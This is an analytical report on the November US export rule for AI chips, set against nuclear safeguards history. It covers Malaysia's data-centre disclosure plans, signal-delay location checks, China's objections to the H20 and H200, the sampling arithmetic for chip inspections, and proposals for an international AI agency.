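WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose these conditions. The 2018 law behind the export controls concerns goods, software and technology, and Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would extend its authority to cloud computing. BIS answers in effect that it still controls the chips and is only restricting what their owners do with them. That argument is stronger for new shipments, which need a licence anyway, than for data centres that already had their chips and Chinese customers before the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say exactly which prohibition the operators of those data centres would be breaking.

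BIS also claims that part of the control is not new, because its older rules already required a licence when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's computing power. It invites companies that read those rules differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

BIS's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that officials also disagreed about the policy. Buyers deciding how much to invest in compliance will know that a rule with a disputed legal basis and reluctant enforcers may not last.

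### What American officials can see

Most of the information will come from exporters' reports and records. For American-owned buyers in the five countries, the exporter's monthly report must name the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the chip model, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. For remote access, the exporter must keep a record of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre won't supply that record, its refusal is at least a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping. The law firms Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read the rule as presuming that the exporter then knows of a violation.

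The reports record the chips that went into a country but don't include a physical count. An inspector at a reactor compares the records with the fuel assemblies in the building, while BIS will have only the records and what customers tell the operator about their ownership. BIS also ended the data-centre version of the Validated End-User programme, which would have allowed its officials to inspect sites in person.

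The table puts the five questions to the UAE and Malaysia under the current rules.

| | UAE | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer is offered | Licence-free chips for its government and ten approved companies | Chips under licence, case by case, with an exemption for American-owned buyers |
| What it has to give | Matching investment in the United States and a commitment to prevent diversion | Customer records from its data centres, and export controls that satisfy BIS |
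| Where else it could buy | Mainly China | Mainly China |
| What officials can see | Who is on the approved list; no inspection right in the published terms | Monthly reports on American-owned buyers, and customer records held by exporters |
| What could follow a breach | Loss of approved status | Refused licences; for a government that tolerates evasion, possible import restrictions |

American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, so buyers can rarely avoid US export conditions by turning to another Western supplier. Chinese chips are the main alternative, and Washington has tried to limit their use too. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. That same month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national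 AI system running on Ascend chips, and her ministry retracted the statement within days.

### Malaysia's disclosure plans

Malaysia has more to lose from the new rule than the other four countries' governments have publicly said they do. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in its data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, or 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. Much of that runs ordinary cloud services rather than AI. But 750 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, or perhaps one megawatt with the rest of the servers and the cooling, so nearly any serious AI project for a Chinese customer would cross the 750-chip threshold.

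On 12 November, four days before the text came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia would require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Malaysia does not license chip imports, and it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country only since July 2025. At the time, it did not require data centres to identify their customers.

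Under the plan, operators will have to declare only chips that fall under American export controls, so a data centre would not have to declare Huawei chips, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The ministry said it would collect customer information over time but did not yet have details of customers based in China. An analyst at MBSB Research told the newspaper that many operators could not simply hand over such details because of confidentiality agreements. Landlords that provide only the building and power may not know who uses the machines.

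Many Malaysian operators will probably have to satisfy their American suppliers before Malaysian law specifies what they may disclose, because BIS's deadline for existing contracts is 17 February and the Digital Ministry expects to put its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027.

Electricity figures would also be of limited help. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's argument that nobody can work out the number of chips at a site from its power use alone, though a large mismatch between power use and chip count might justify a closer look. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would visit sites.

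Malaysia wants to do the checking itself. Johari said that if the American authorities needed confirmation, "they can always check with the government for us to confirm". Inspection by the buyer's own government has precedents, including Euratom and India's audits of CIRUS. Euratom's inspections worked tolerably well because several governments watched one another. Here Malaysia would be the only government checking, and its data-centre industry earns much of its income from the customers in question. The government does have a strong reason to make its checks convincing, since BIS will consider how well a country enforces its export controls when deciding on licences.

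The United States, Singapore and Malaysia had cooperated poorly until then. Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request to his government about the case.

YTL Power, whose parent group is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. Nvidia already limits its cloud partners' business with Chinese customers to 49%, just below the 50% threshold at which BIS says its older rules applied.

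### Finding a chip by signal delay

A chip could also report on itself. The most practical proposal relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret digital key into each chip.
2. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip answered, and measures how long the answer took.

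If the round trip takes time t and light travels at speed c, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

Light covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km, because the signal travels both ways. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km away, so an answer from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, and the chip needs a moment to sign, so the chip is usually much closer than the calculated limit.

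A smuggler can delay a chip's response but cannot speed it up, and a delay draws suspicion because it makes the chip look farther away than it is. However, someone who extracted the chip's key could respond from a different machine near the server. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, and a slow network can make the response useless even when the chip is where its buyer says it is. The method also needs enough servers near the places where buyers say their chips are.

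Regular signal-delay checks would give something close to the stocktake that the November rule lacks. A missing chip would either stop responding or respond too late. The checks do not identify the user, however, so they would not detect a Chinese company renting 1,000 H100s in Johor, because the chips would be where they are supposed to be. Signal delay can help catch smuggling, but control over remote access still depends on customer records or on some way of seeing what the chips are computing.

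Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would instead require export-controlled AI chips to have a way of verifying their location within six months of the bill becoming law. It would also require exporters to report signs that chips had been diverted or tampered with. Both this bill and the Remote Access Security Act will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. The November rule regulates exporters and data centres and does not require chips to report their location.

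### China's objections to the H20 and H200

The Cotton bill had an effect in China without becoming law. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker chip, to stay within earlier American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the United States required a licence to sell it there, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant licences. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no hidden access and could not be switched off remotely. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

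Under a rule of January 2026, BIS agreed to consider licences to export chips of the H200's class to China. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. The exporter had to show that production for China would not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, the buyer had to have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips (BIS 2026). Few H200s reached China afterwards.

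It is tempting to read this as proof that buyers will refuse governed chips, but three different causes could have produced it.

The Chinese regulator's complaint was specific, and its fear of foreign control is reasonable. A chip that can report its location to a foreign server already has part of what it would need to be controlled by one. Sending every H200 through an American laboratory would do little to reassure a suspicious buyer. But China published no evidence of a tracking feature in the H20. Chinese companies have also been renting large amounts of computing power in Malaysia, where the foreign owner and, since November, American regulators have far more control over them than a tracked chip in Shanghai would give anyone. The companies, at least, seem willing to accept considerable foreign control to get the chips.

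Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so that Huawei and its domestic rivals have the sales to pay for better ones. In late 2025 it told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. This industrial policy, unlike fear of tracking, explains why officials discouraged foreign chips in general and not only those under suspicion. A security warning would also be a convenient way to carry out the policy, because officials could cite a reason other than protecting domestic industry.

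Because of American licensing, a buyer in China could not count on getting the chips even if its own government approved. Washington stopped H20 sales and reopened them within four months, and it decided each H200 order case by case, with conditions the buyer could not fully control. Some of the shortfall in imports would have occurred even if Beijing had welcomed the chips.

Industrial policy is probably the main reason for the Chinese government's part in the outcome. The government had been promoting domestic chips long before anyone proposed tracking, and it remained reluctant about the H200 even after Nvidia had denied the allegations about the H20. Its fear of control may be sincere, but both motives lead to the same decision, so import figures alone cannot show which one mattered more. A clean test would require a foreign chip that has no tracking and that Washington licenses freely.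 No such chip of this power has been on sale in China since American rules stopped sales of Nvidia's H800 in late 2023.

The November rule may provide rougher evidence of whether tracking is the main obstacle to H200 imports. If it forces Chinese companies out of data centres in Malaysia, they will have to choose between domestic chips and imported H200s, and Beijing will have to decide how many imports to allow. If Beijing suddenly becomes willing to approve them while the American testing is still in place, that would suggest tracking was never the main obstacle.

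## What carries over from reactors to AI chips and what does not

The November 2026 rule has the basic parts of a nuclear supply condition: a licence before delivery, records from the buyer, and the threat of refusing later orders. But reactors and AI chips are very different, which would make a chip regime easier to run than nuclear safeguards in some ways and harder in others.

| Feature | Reactors and fuel | AI chips | Effect on a chip regime |
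|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Several competing reactor makers, under 48 governments | One to three companies at many steps | Easier to set terms, while the lead lasts |
| Length of dependence | Decades of fuel, parts and service | A few years, until better chips arrive | A cut-off hurts less at first, but terms come up for renewal more often |
| Buyers | States, or utilities that answer to them | Mostly companies | Easier to punish, harder to identify |
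| Use from abroad | Impossible | Routine, over the internet | Knowing where a chip is does not show who uses it |
| What inspectors can see | Place, quantity and composition | Place and quantity | Harder to recognise forbidden use |
| Treaty and inspector | The NPT and the IAEA | Neither | Faster decisions, with less claim to be neutral |

### Suppliers, and how long a buyer needs them

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce them. If the United States, Taiwan and the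 Netherlands hold to the same terms, no other Western supplier can undercut them the way West Germany and Switzerland undercut Canada's terms in Argentina.

Control is much weaker further down the supply chain, where chips, unlike reactors, can be smuggled. Nvidia's chips reach customers through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, 2026). Nvidia is liable for a reseller's actions only if it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips. In 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips within eight months.

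The concentration of supply at the top may not last either. Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, judged that China was unlikely to export many leading chips because it could not make enough for its own needs. He thought it might compete sooner in inference, the everyday running of trained models, because some of that work needs fewer of the best chips. The hardware that could enforce export conditions is years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and four more years for enough of them to spread. Even if work had started in April 2026, when Ansari wrote, such chips would not be in wide use until sometime between late 2031 and 2034.

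A reactor needs fuel and parts for decades, which is why Taiwan took American threats seriously. An AI chip mainly needs electricity. If exports stop, the data centre keeps running, and its owner falls behind only as competitors install better chips. But because chips are soon outdated, a supplier that sets poor terms for one generation can set better ones for the next, and a buyer that wants to keep up will have to consider them. Nuclear terms can last for decades. India's CIRUS reactor ran under its 1956 terms until 2010, and China used the 1992 exception for old contracts to justify reactors it announced 18 years later.

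Old chips stay useful for longer because software improves. Stanford's AI Index, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026), found that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, so better models and software probably account for most of the drop. A threshold of 750 H100s would therefore need regular revision, whereas the IAEA can keep 8 kg of plutonium as its significant quantity for decades.

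### Companies as buyers, and customers abroad

Nuclear suppliers mostly bargained with governments. AI is largely a private business. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two (Klyman and Piliero, *AI and the A-bomb*, 2024). A supplier government can fine a company or prosecute its managers, which it can't do to a state. But a company can hide its owners behind shell companies, or close and reopen under another name.

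A company is also responsible only for its own chips. Terms that bind a single data centre therefore resemble item-specific safeguards, and a neighbouring warehouse can lawfully stay closed to inspectors. To get anything close to comprehensive coverage, a supplier needs the host government to act, as Malaysia plans to. But O'Keefe warns that governments may be tempted to be lenient with their national champions.

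Remote access has no nuclear equivalent. Plutonium made in a reactor stays there until someone moves a heavy, radioactive load. A customer in Shanghai can use a chip in Johor remotely, and the trained model is just as easy to transfer. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that anyone with a trained model's weights can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Inspectors can still count plutonium years after a reactor makes it, but counting chips does little to contain a model that already exists.

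Renting gives suppliers a better penalty than selling does. A data centre operator can lock out a remote customer within minutes, whereas nobody can easily take back a reactor that has run for years. A government worried about what a buyer will do with chips might therefore prefer that a trusted company rent them out under supervision, provided the company reports honestly on its customers.

### What an inspector can tell from a chip

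Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear controls benefit from a sharp line between civil and military work, and that AI has no such line. The nuclear line is less sharp than they claim. They class reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, yet Japan has long planned to reprocess fuel for its power industry, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Shavit, by contrast, cites centrifuges as evidence that inspectors have already learned to police a technology with both civil and military uses.

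Nuclear inspectors can tell how close uranium is to weapons grade by measuring its share of uranium-235, and traces on a wall can reveal enrichment that a state never declared. Chip inspectors have no equivalent measurement, because training a harmful model requires the same chips as training a useful one. Shavit notes that the two differ at most in their code and data. Ansari reports that software using power and network readings has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate modelling, and not harmful training from useful training.

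There is also no physical basis for saying how many chips are too many. The 750-chip threshold is an administrative choice, whereas the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium is tied to the amount needed for a bomb. An operator that slightly exceeds the chip threshold has broken a rule but has not obviously become dangerous, so a supplier will find it harder to justify a severe penalty.

Finally, no treaty obliges chip buyers to accept checks, and no neutral agency carries them out. In the 1950s some nuclear buyers preferred American inspectors to international ones, so the lack of a neutral agency need not prevent a bargain. But it leaves the checks to BIS, which Avellar and Grunewald describe as having a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.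 They want private auditors to do much of the checking, but BIS has not yet set up a system to accredit them.

### Checking 400 chips out of 100,000

Chips resemble reactor fuel in one helpful way. They are whole, numbered items, so an inspector can count them without the measurement errors of a reprocessing plant. The inspector doesn't need to check them all. Safeguards inspectors choose the size of a random sample with this formula:

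n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here N is the number of items on the list, d is the number of missing items the inspector wants to be able to detect, β is the accepted risk of overlooking all of them, and n is the number to check. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. If an inspector picks n of N chips at random, any one chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample.
2. The chance that all d missing chips escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d.
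3. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

Suppose a country has declared 100,000 H100s and 750 of them, roughly the threshold in the November rule, have gone to a secret data centre. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, β is 0.05. Then 0.05^(1/750) is about 0.99601, and n, the number of chips to check, is 100,000 × 0.00399, or 399.

| Missing chips, out of 100,000 | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
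|---|---|
| 7,500 | 40 |
| 750 | 399 |
| 75 | 3,916 |
| 2 | 77,639 |

Chip inspectors have an easier task here than nuclear inspectors. Two used fuel assemblies from a large light-water reactor typically hold a significant quantity of plutonium, in which case an inspector has to check 776 assemblies out of a stock of 1,000. A few missing chips matter much less than a few missing assemblies, so a chip inspector needs to check only 0.4% of the stock.

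The checks would also take little labor. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year if owners brought them to a central place, so 400 chips would take one inspector under five months. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip already in China would be hard to bring back in time. BIS could also check 100 chips each quarter instead of 400 at once. If the chips stayed missing all year, the four samples together would give about the same 95% chance of finding a gap, with a 53% chance of finding one in the first quarter.

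### Three assumptions behind the sample

The calculation assumes a complete list, a random choice and identities that nobody can fake. None of the three is secure for chips today.

*A complete list.* BIS's records show what exporters have shipped, which Avellar and Grunewald point out differs from what is on site now. Some of the difference comes from failed chips. A study they cite, of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, found that operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an honest owner of 100,000 chips would retire 450 a year. If a year's retired chips stayed on the list, an inspector checking a sample of 400 would find about two missing without any theft, compared with three if 750 chips had been stolen. The inspector would need the scrap records before drawing any conclusion.

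A full list of new chips is achievable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspection of chip factories, including audits of their stocks, as highly feasible within a year, and finds that secretly building a whole chip supply chain appears very difficult. Older chips are harder to list. Shavit wrote in 2023 that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might never locate some of them.

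The inspector must choose chips at random so that the owner cannot know in advance which ones will be requested. Otherwise the owner could borrow machines from another site, which is far easier with servers than with fuel assemblies. Drawing the sample from every site at once, with a short deadline, makes borrowing much harder.

Chip inspections need identities that nobody can fake. In 2026, American prosecutors indicted three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling servers to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the conspirators showed inspectors dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. If dummies replaced half of the 750 missing chips and fooled the inspector, the chance of finding a gap with 399 checks would fall from 95% to 78%. If they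 replaced nine-tenths, it would fall to 26%. The remedy is to switch on each sampled chip and have it sign a message with its built-in key, though this takes longer than reading a serial number.

### Chips off the list, and forbidden work on listed chips

A sample drawn from a list cannot find chips that were never on it. To find those, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests methods that work without the host's permission, such as satellite and infrared images, electricity data, customs records, bank reports and whistleblowers. Images and electricity data would suit a site with a power supply as large as Tarmiya's in Iraq, but they would do little to find 750 H100s, which could sit in an ordinary office building. Wasil and colleagues also note that a state could put a data centre underground or inside a power station.

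The sample also can't show what a listed chip has been computing. Shavit's scheme tries to fill this gap. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, at random times. If an inspector found such a fingerprint, the owner would have to produce the training record that explained it, and the inspector would check that the record really led to those weights. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is at least

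s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × Tₘ / T

This is close to the safeguards formula. H is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run, a is the number one chip can do in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. So H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could have done the run, and dividing it by C, the number of chips the owner has, gives the smallest share of the owner's chips that the run could have used. The term with f, the number of fingerprints a chip saves per day, is the chance that a chip in the run saved at least one fingerprint during the monitoring period Tₘ. Shavit sets p, the chance of catching the run, at 90%.

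A training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 4,030 H100s running for a year. To catch it among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check about 60 chips a year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, needs only ten H100s for a year, so catching it would take about 24,300 checks. The method therefore suits rules on very large runs but is impractical for small ones. For a worldwide stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

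Those numbers apply only to chips that run the logging software. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model or doing unrelated scientific work, so owners would have to be allowed to exempt some chips, and an owner who wanted to break the rules would use the exempt ones. The scheme also needs a dependable way to check training records without seeing the owner's data, which Shavit treats as an open research problem.

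### Proposals that borrow from the nuclear model

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's speech, is the proposal closest to the original nuclear bargain. Member states would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and keep the hardware from states outside the group. A member that broke its commitments could be expelled and lose access to chips and software. O'Keefe sees a danger in sharing the benefits. A state that received chips and model weights could take them and leave, much as India kept CIRUS and its plutonium. He also lists subsidised access to models that run elsewhere as a possible benefit, which is safer because the members could withdraw it.

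Belfield would attach the condition to the state instead of the data centre. An International AI Agency would check each country's regulation of advanced AI, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement" only countries that passed could import the best chips. This is closer to the suppliers' 1992 rule than to the November rule, which mostly concerns individual exports and customers. Belfield would start with a registry of numbered chips, then add random audits, then security features on the chips, and only then link imports to the agency's findings. This order is sensible because the agency could not verify much without the registry. But nuclear suppliers took 14 years to move from their first published guidelines to the 1992 rule, and for much of that time France was the main obstacle. A single reluctant government could also hold up a chip agreement if it controlled TSMC or ASML.

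Baker also recommends building an incomplete inspection system for chips now, with powers that governments can extend quickly once they want to, because every strong nuclear inspection system he studied grew out of a weaker one. He estimates that direct inspection would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less. He thinks secrecy need not rule out inspection, since the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Nuclear safeguards did grow stronger in the way he describes, but slowly. It took 36 years to get from the first rules of 1961 to the Additional Protocol, and the largest steps followed India's test and the discovery of Iraq's programme. Ansari estimates that the period in which a few countries control chip production may be much shorter than that.

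*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the most attention to the buyer's fear of hidden controls, which China raised over the H20. It proposes adding to each AI chip a separate security processor that could prove how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. Rival blocs could each design one, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed, so neither side would have to trust the other's design. An international body would oversee the factories and test one in every thousand finished devices at random. If someone had slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, that rate would give a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. Testing three in every thousand would raise the chance to 95%.

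This addresses a suspicious buyer's concerns far better than testing in an American laboratory, but it requires rival governments to cooperate on the most commercially valuable hardware in the world. Ansari's survey of 20 hardware mechanisms finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least mature. He recommends aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because nobody can make a chip that a determined state could not open.

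Avellar and Grunewald consider what BIS could have working in about a year and rate ten checks. The three they consider highly effective (site visits, random returns and signal-delay tests) all establish where a chip is. They rate their best checks on who uses a chip, or for what, as medium. This is a problem for the November rule, which mainly targets remote use. They cite Iraq as a warning against relying on visits to declared sites, and would combine cheap continuous checks with inspections wherever something looks wrong.

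Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, writes from the buyer's side, mainly about models whose weights anyone can download. He argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative drives users to smugglers and unmonitored providers. He wants security features in the hardware and a multilateral body with functions like the IAEA's. The smuggling cases show that restrictions lead some buyers to smugglers, but not how many of them would have accepted supervised access. Brazil's own nuclear history is a reason for caution, because its navy built uninspected centrifuges even though the country had safeguarded West German plants.

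### Doubts about an IAEA for AI

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that states act together only when they agree that a threat is credible and know what it is. Everyone understood what a nuclear bomb does, but as of June 2023, he wrote, nobody had established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world.

This is a serious objection to a treaty but a weaker one to a condition of supply. The United States demanded inspection, and later comprehensive safeguards, long before the suppliers jointly adopted either condition. A supplier with few competitors can act on its own judgement of the risk. Agreement about the danger also did less for nuclear controls than Stewart's argument might suggest, since France and West Germany knew what nuclear weapons could do and still sold to buyers that refused comprehensive safeguards.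 But disagreement about the risk will matter whenever Washington needs help from other governments.

A second objection is that AI is not a physical thing that anyone can seal or count. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, which summarises the case against the model, lists this objection alongside the dominance of private companies. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also consider the two technologies too different for the nuclear model to work well. Supporters reply that chips are physical even if models are not, and Klyman and Piliero, who are also critics, agree that computing power is the one part of AI that governments can control. This reply holds for the creation of the largest models but doesn't address models that developers have already released.

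AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and argues that chips cannot serve the same purpose as fissile material. It describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which must control something that nobody else can get. In its account, plutonium and enriched uranium meet this condition but chips do not, because smugglers move chips, China can learn to make them, and better software reduces the need for them.

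This argument overstates the leverage that nuclear suppliers had. North Korea made plutonium in its own reactor, and South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all enriched uranium at home. For most countries, making a leading AI chip would be harder than any of that. The argument is stronger on AI. A state needs a minimum amount of plutonium to build a bomb, but a company with second-best chips can still have a model that is somewhat slower or more expensive. So a buyer that rejects the conditions gives up less than a would-be nuclear state did, and it can expect the gap between its chips and the best ones to narrow.

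Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into limits on behaviour, and cite the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which made each navy warn the other of dangerous manoeuvres. Governments could give similar notice of large training runs. Supply conditions would still be needed, because someone would have to check whether the notices were complete, and counting chips is one of the few ways to do that.

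### Which nuclear failures would come sooner

Nuclear suppliers took years to discover that a country could run inspected and uninspected programmes side by side. A chip regime would face this problem from the start, because untracked older chips are already in use and the declarations Malaysia plans to require would leave out Huawei chips. A buyer could open its declared American chips to inspection and do its sensitive work on undeclared ones, as India did when it accepted inspections at Tarapur and used CIRUS for sensitive work.

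Suppliers would also repeat Canada's mistake at CIRUS of setting terms after delivery, because chips ship in weeks and governments take months to write rules. The November rule's deadline for existing data centres is an attempt to attach conditions to goods the buyer already owns.

Arguments over what counts as peaceful use could last longer for AI chips than they did with India. The 1974 explosion forced other governments to respond, whatever India had meant by its promise of peaceful use. Baker describes a network of about 300 sensor stations that now monitors for nuclear tests. A forbidden training run produces no comparable signal, so a breach might be discovered only through a whistleblower or a finished model, if at all.

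The failure at Tuwaitha, where inspectors never entered the building next door, would be easier to repeat with AI chips, because a small cluster needs a room, power and cooling, while Iraq needed large plants with unusual equipment.

### Which failures a chip regime might avoid

Chips in a data centre can be counted individually, so inspectors would not face the measurement error they face at a large reprocessing plant. If the list of chips is accurate, checking a few hundred is enough to tell whether a large number are missing.

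The long delay between a finding and a penalty is also avoidable. Many governments had to agree on sanctions against North Korea, but BIS can refuse the next chip shipment on its own. However, the US government can also forgive a violation without anyone else's agreement. Washington has already relaxed its terms for India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, so a buyer with enough to offer might reasonably expect to negotiate its way past a chip condition too.

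Competition from a supplier with looser terms may come later in AI chips than it did in the nuclear trade, where the Soviet Union announced its first offers of reactors 13 months after Eisenhower's speech. China is the only likely rival in AI chips, and for now much depends on whether its factories can make enough to export as well as supply their home market.

A chip buyer that expelled inspectors would be in a weaker position than North Korea was in 2002, because North Korea still had the plutonium in its spent fuel. The buyer's chips would keep working, but they would lose value each year and it would get no replacements. Winter-Levy describes a fear among advocates of tight controls that a host government might seize a data centre because it expected a major AI breakthrough soon. It would then need the chips for only a year or two, and a cut-off would come too late to matter.
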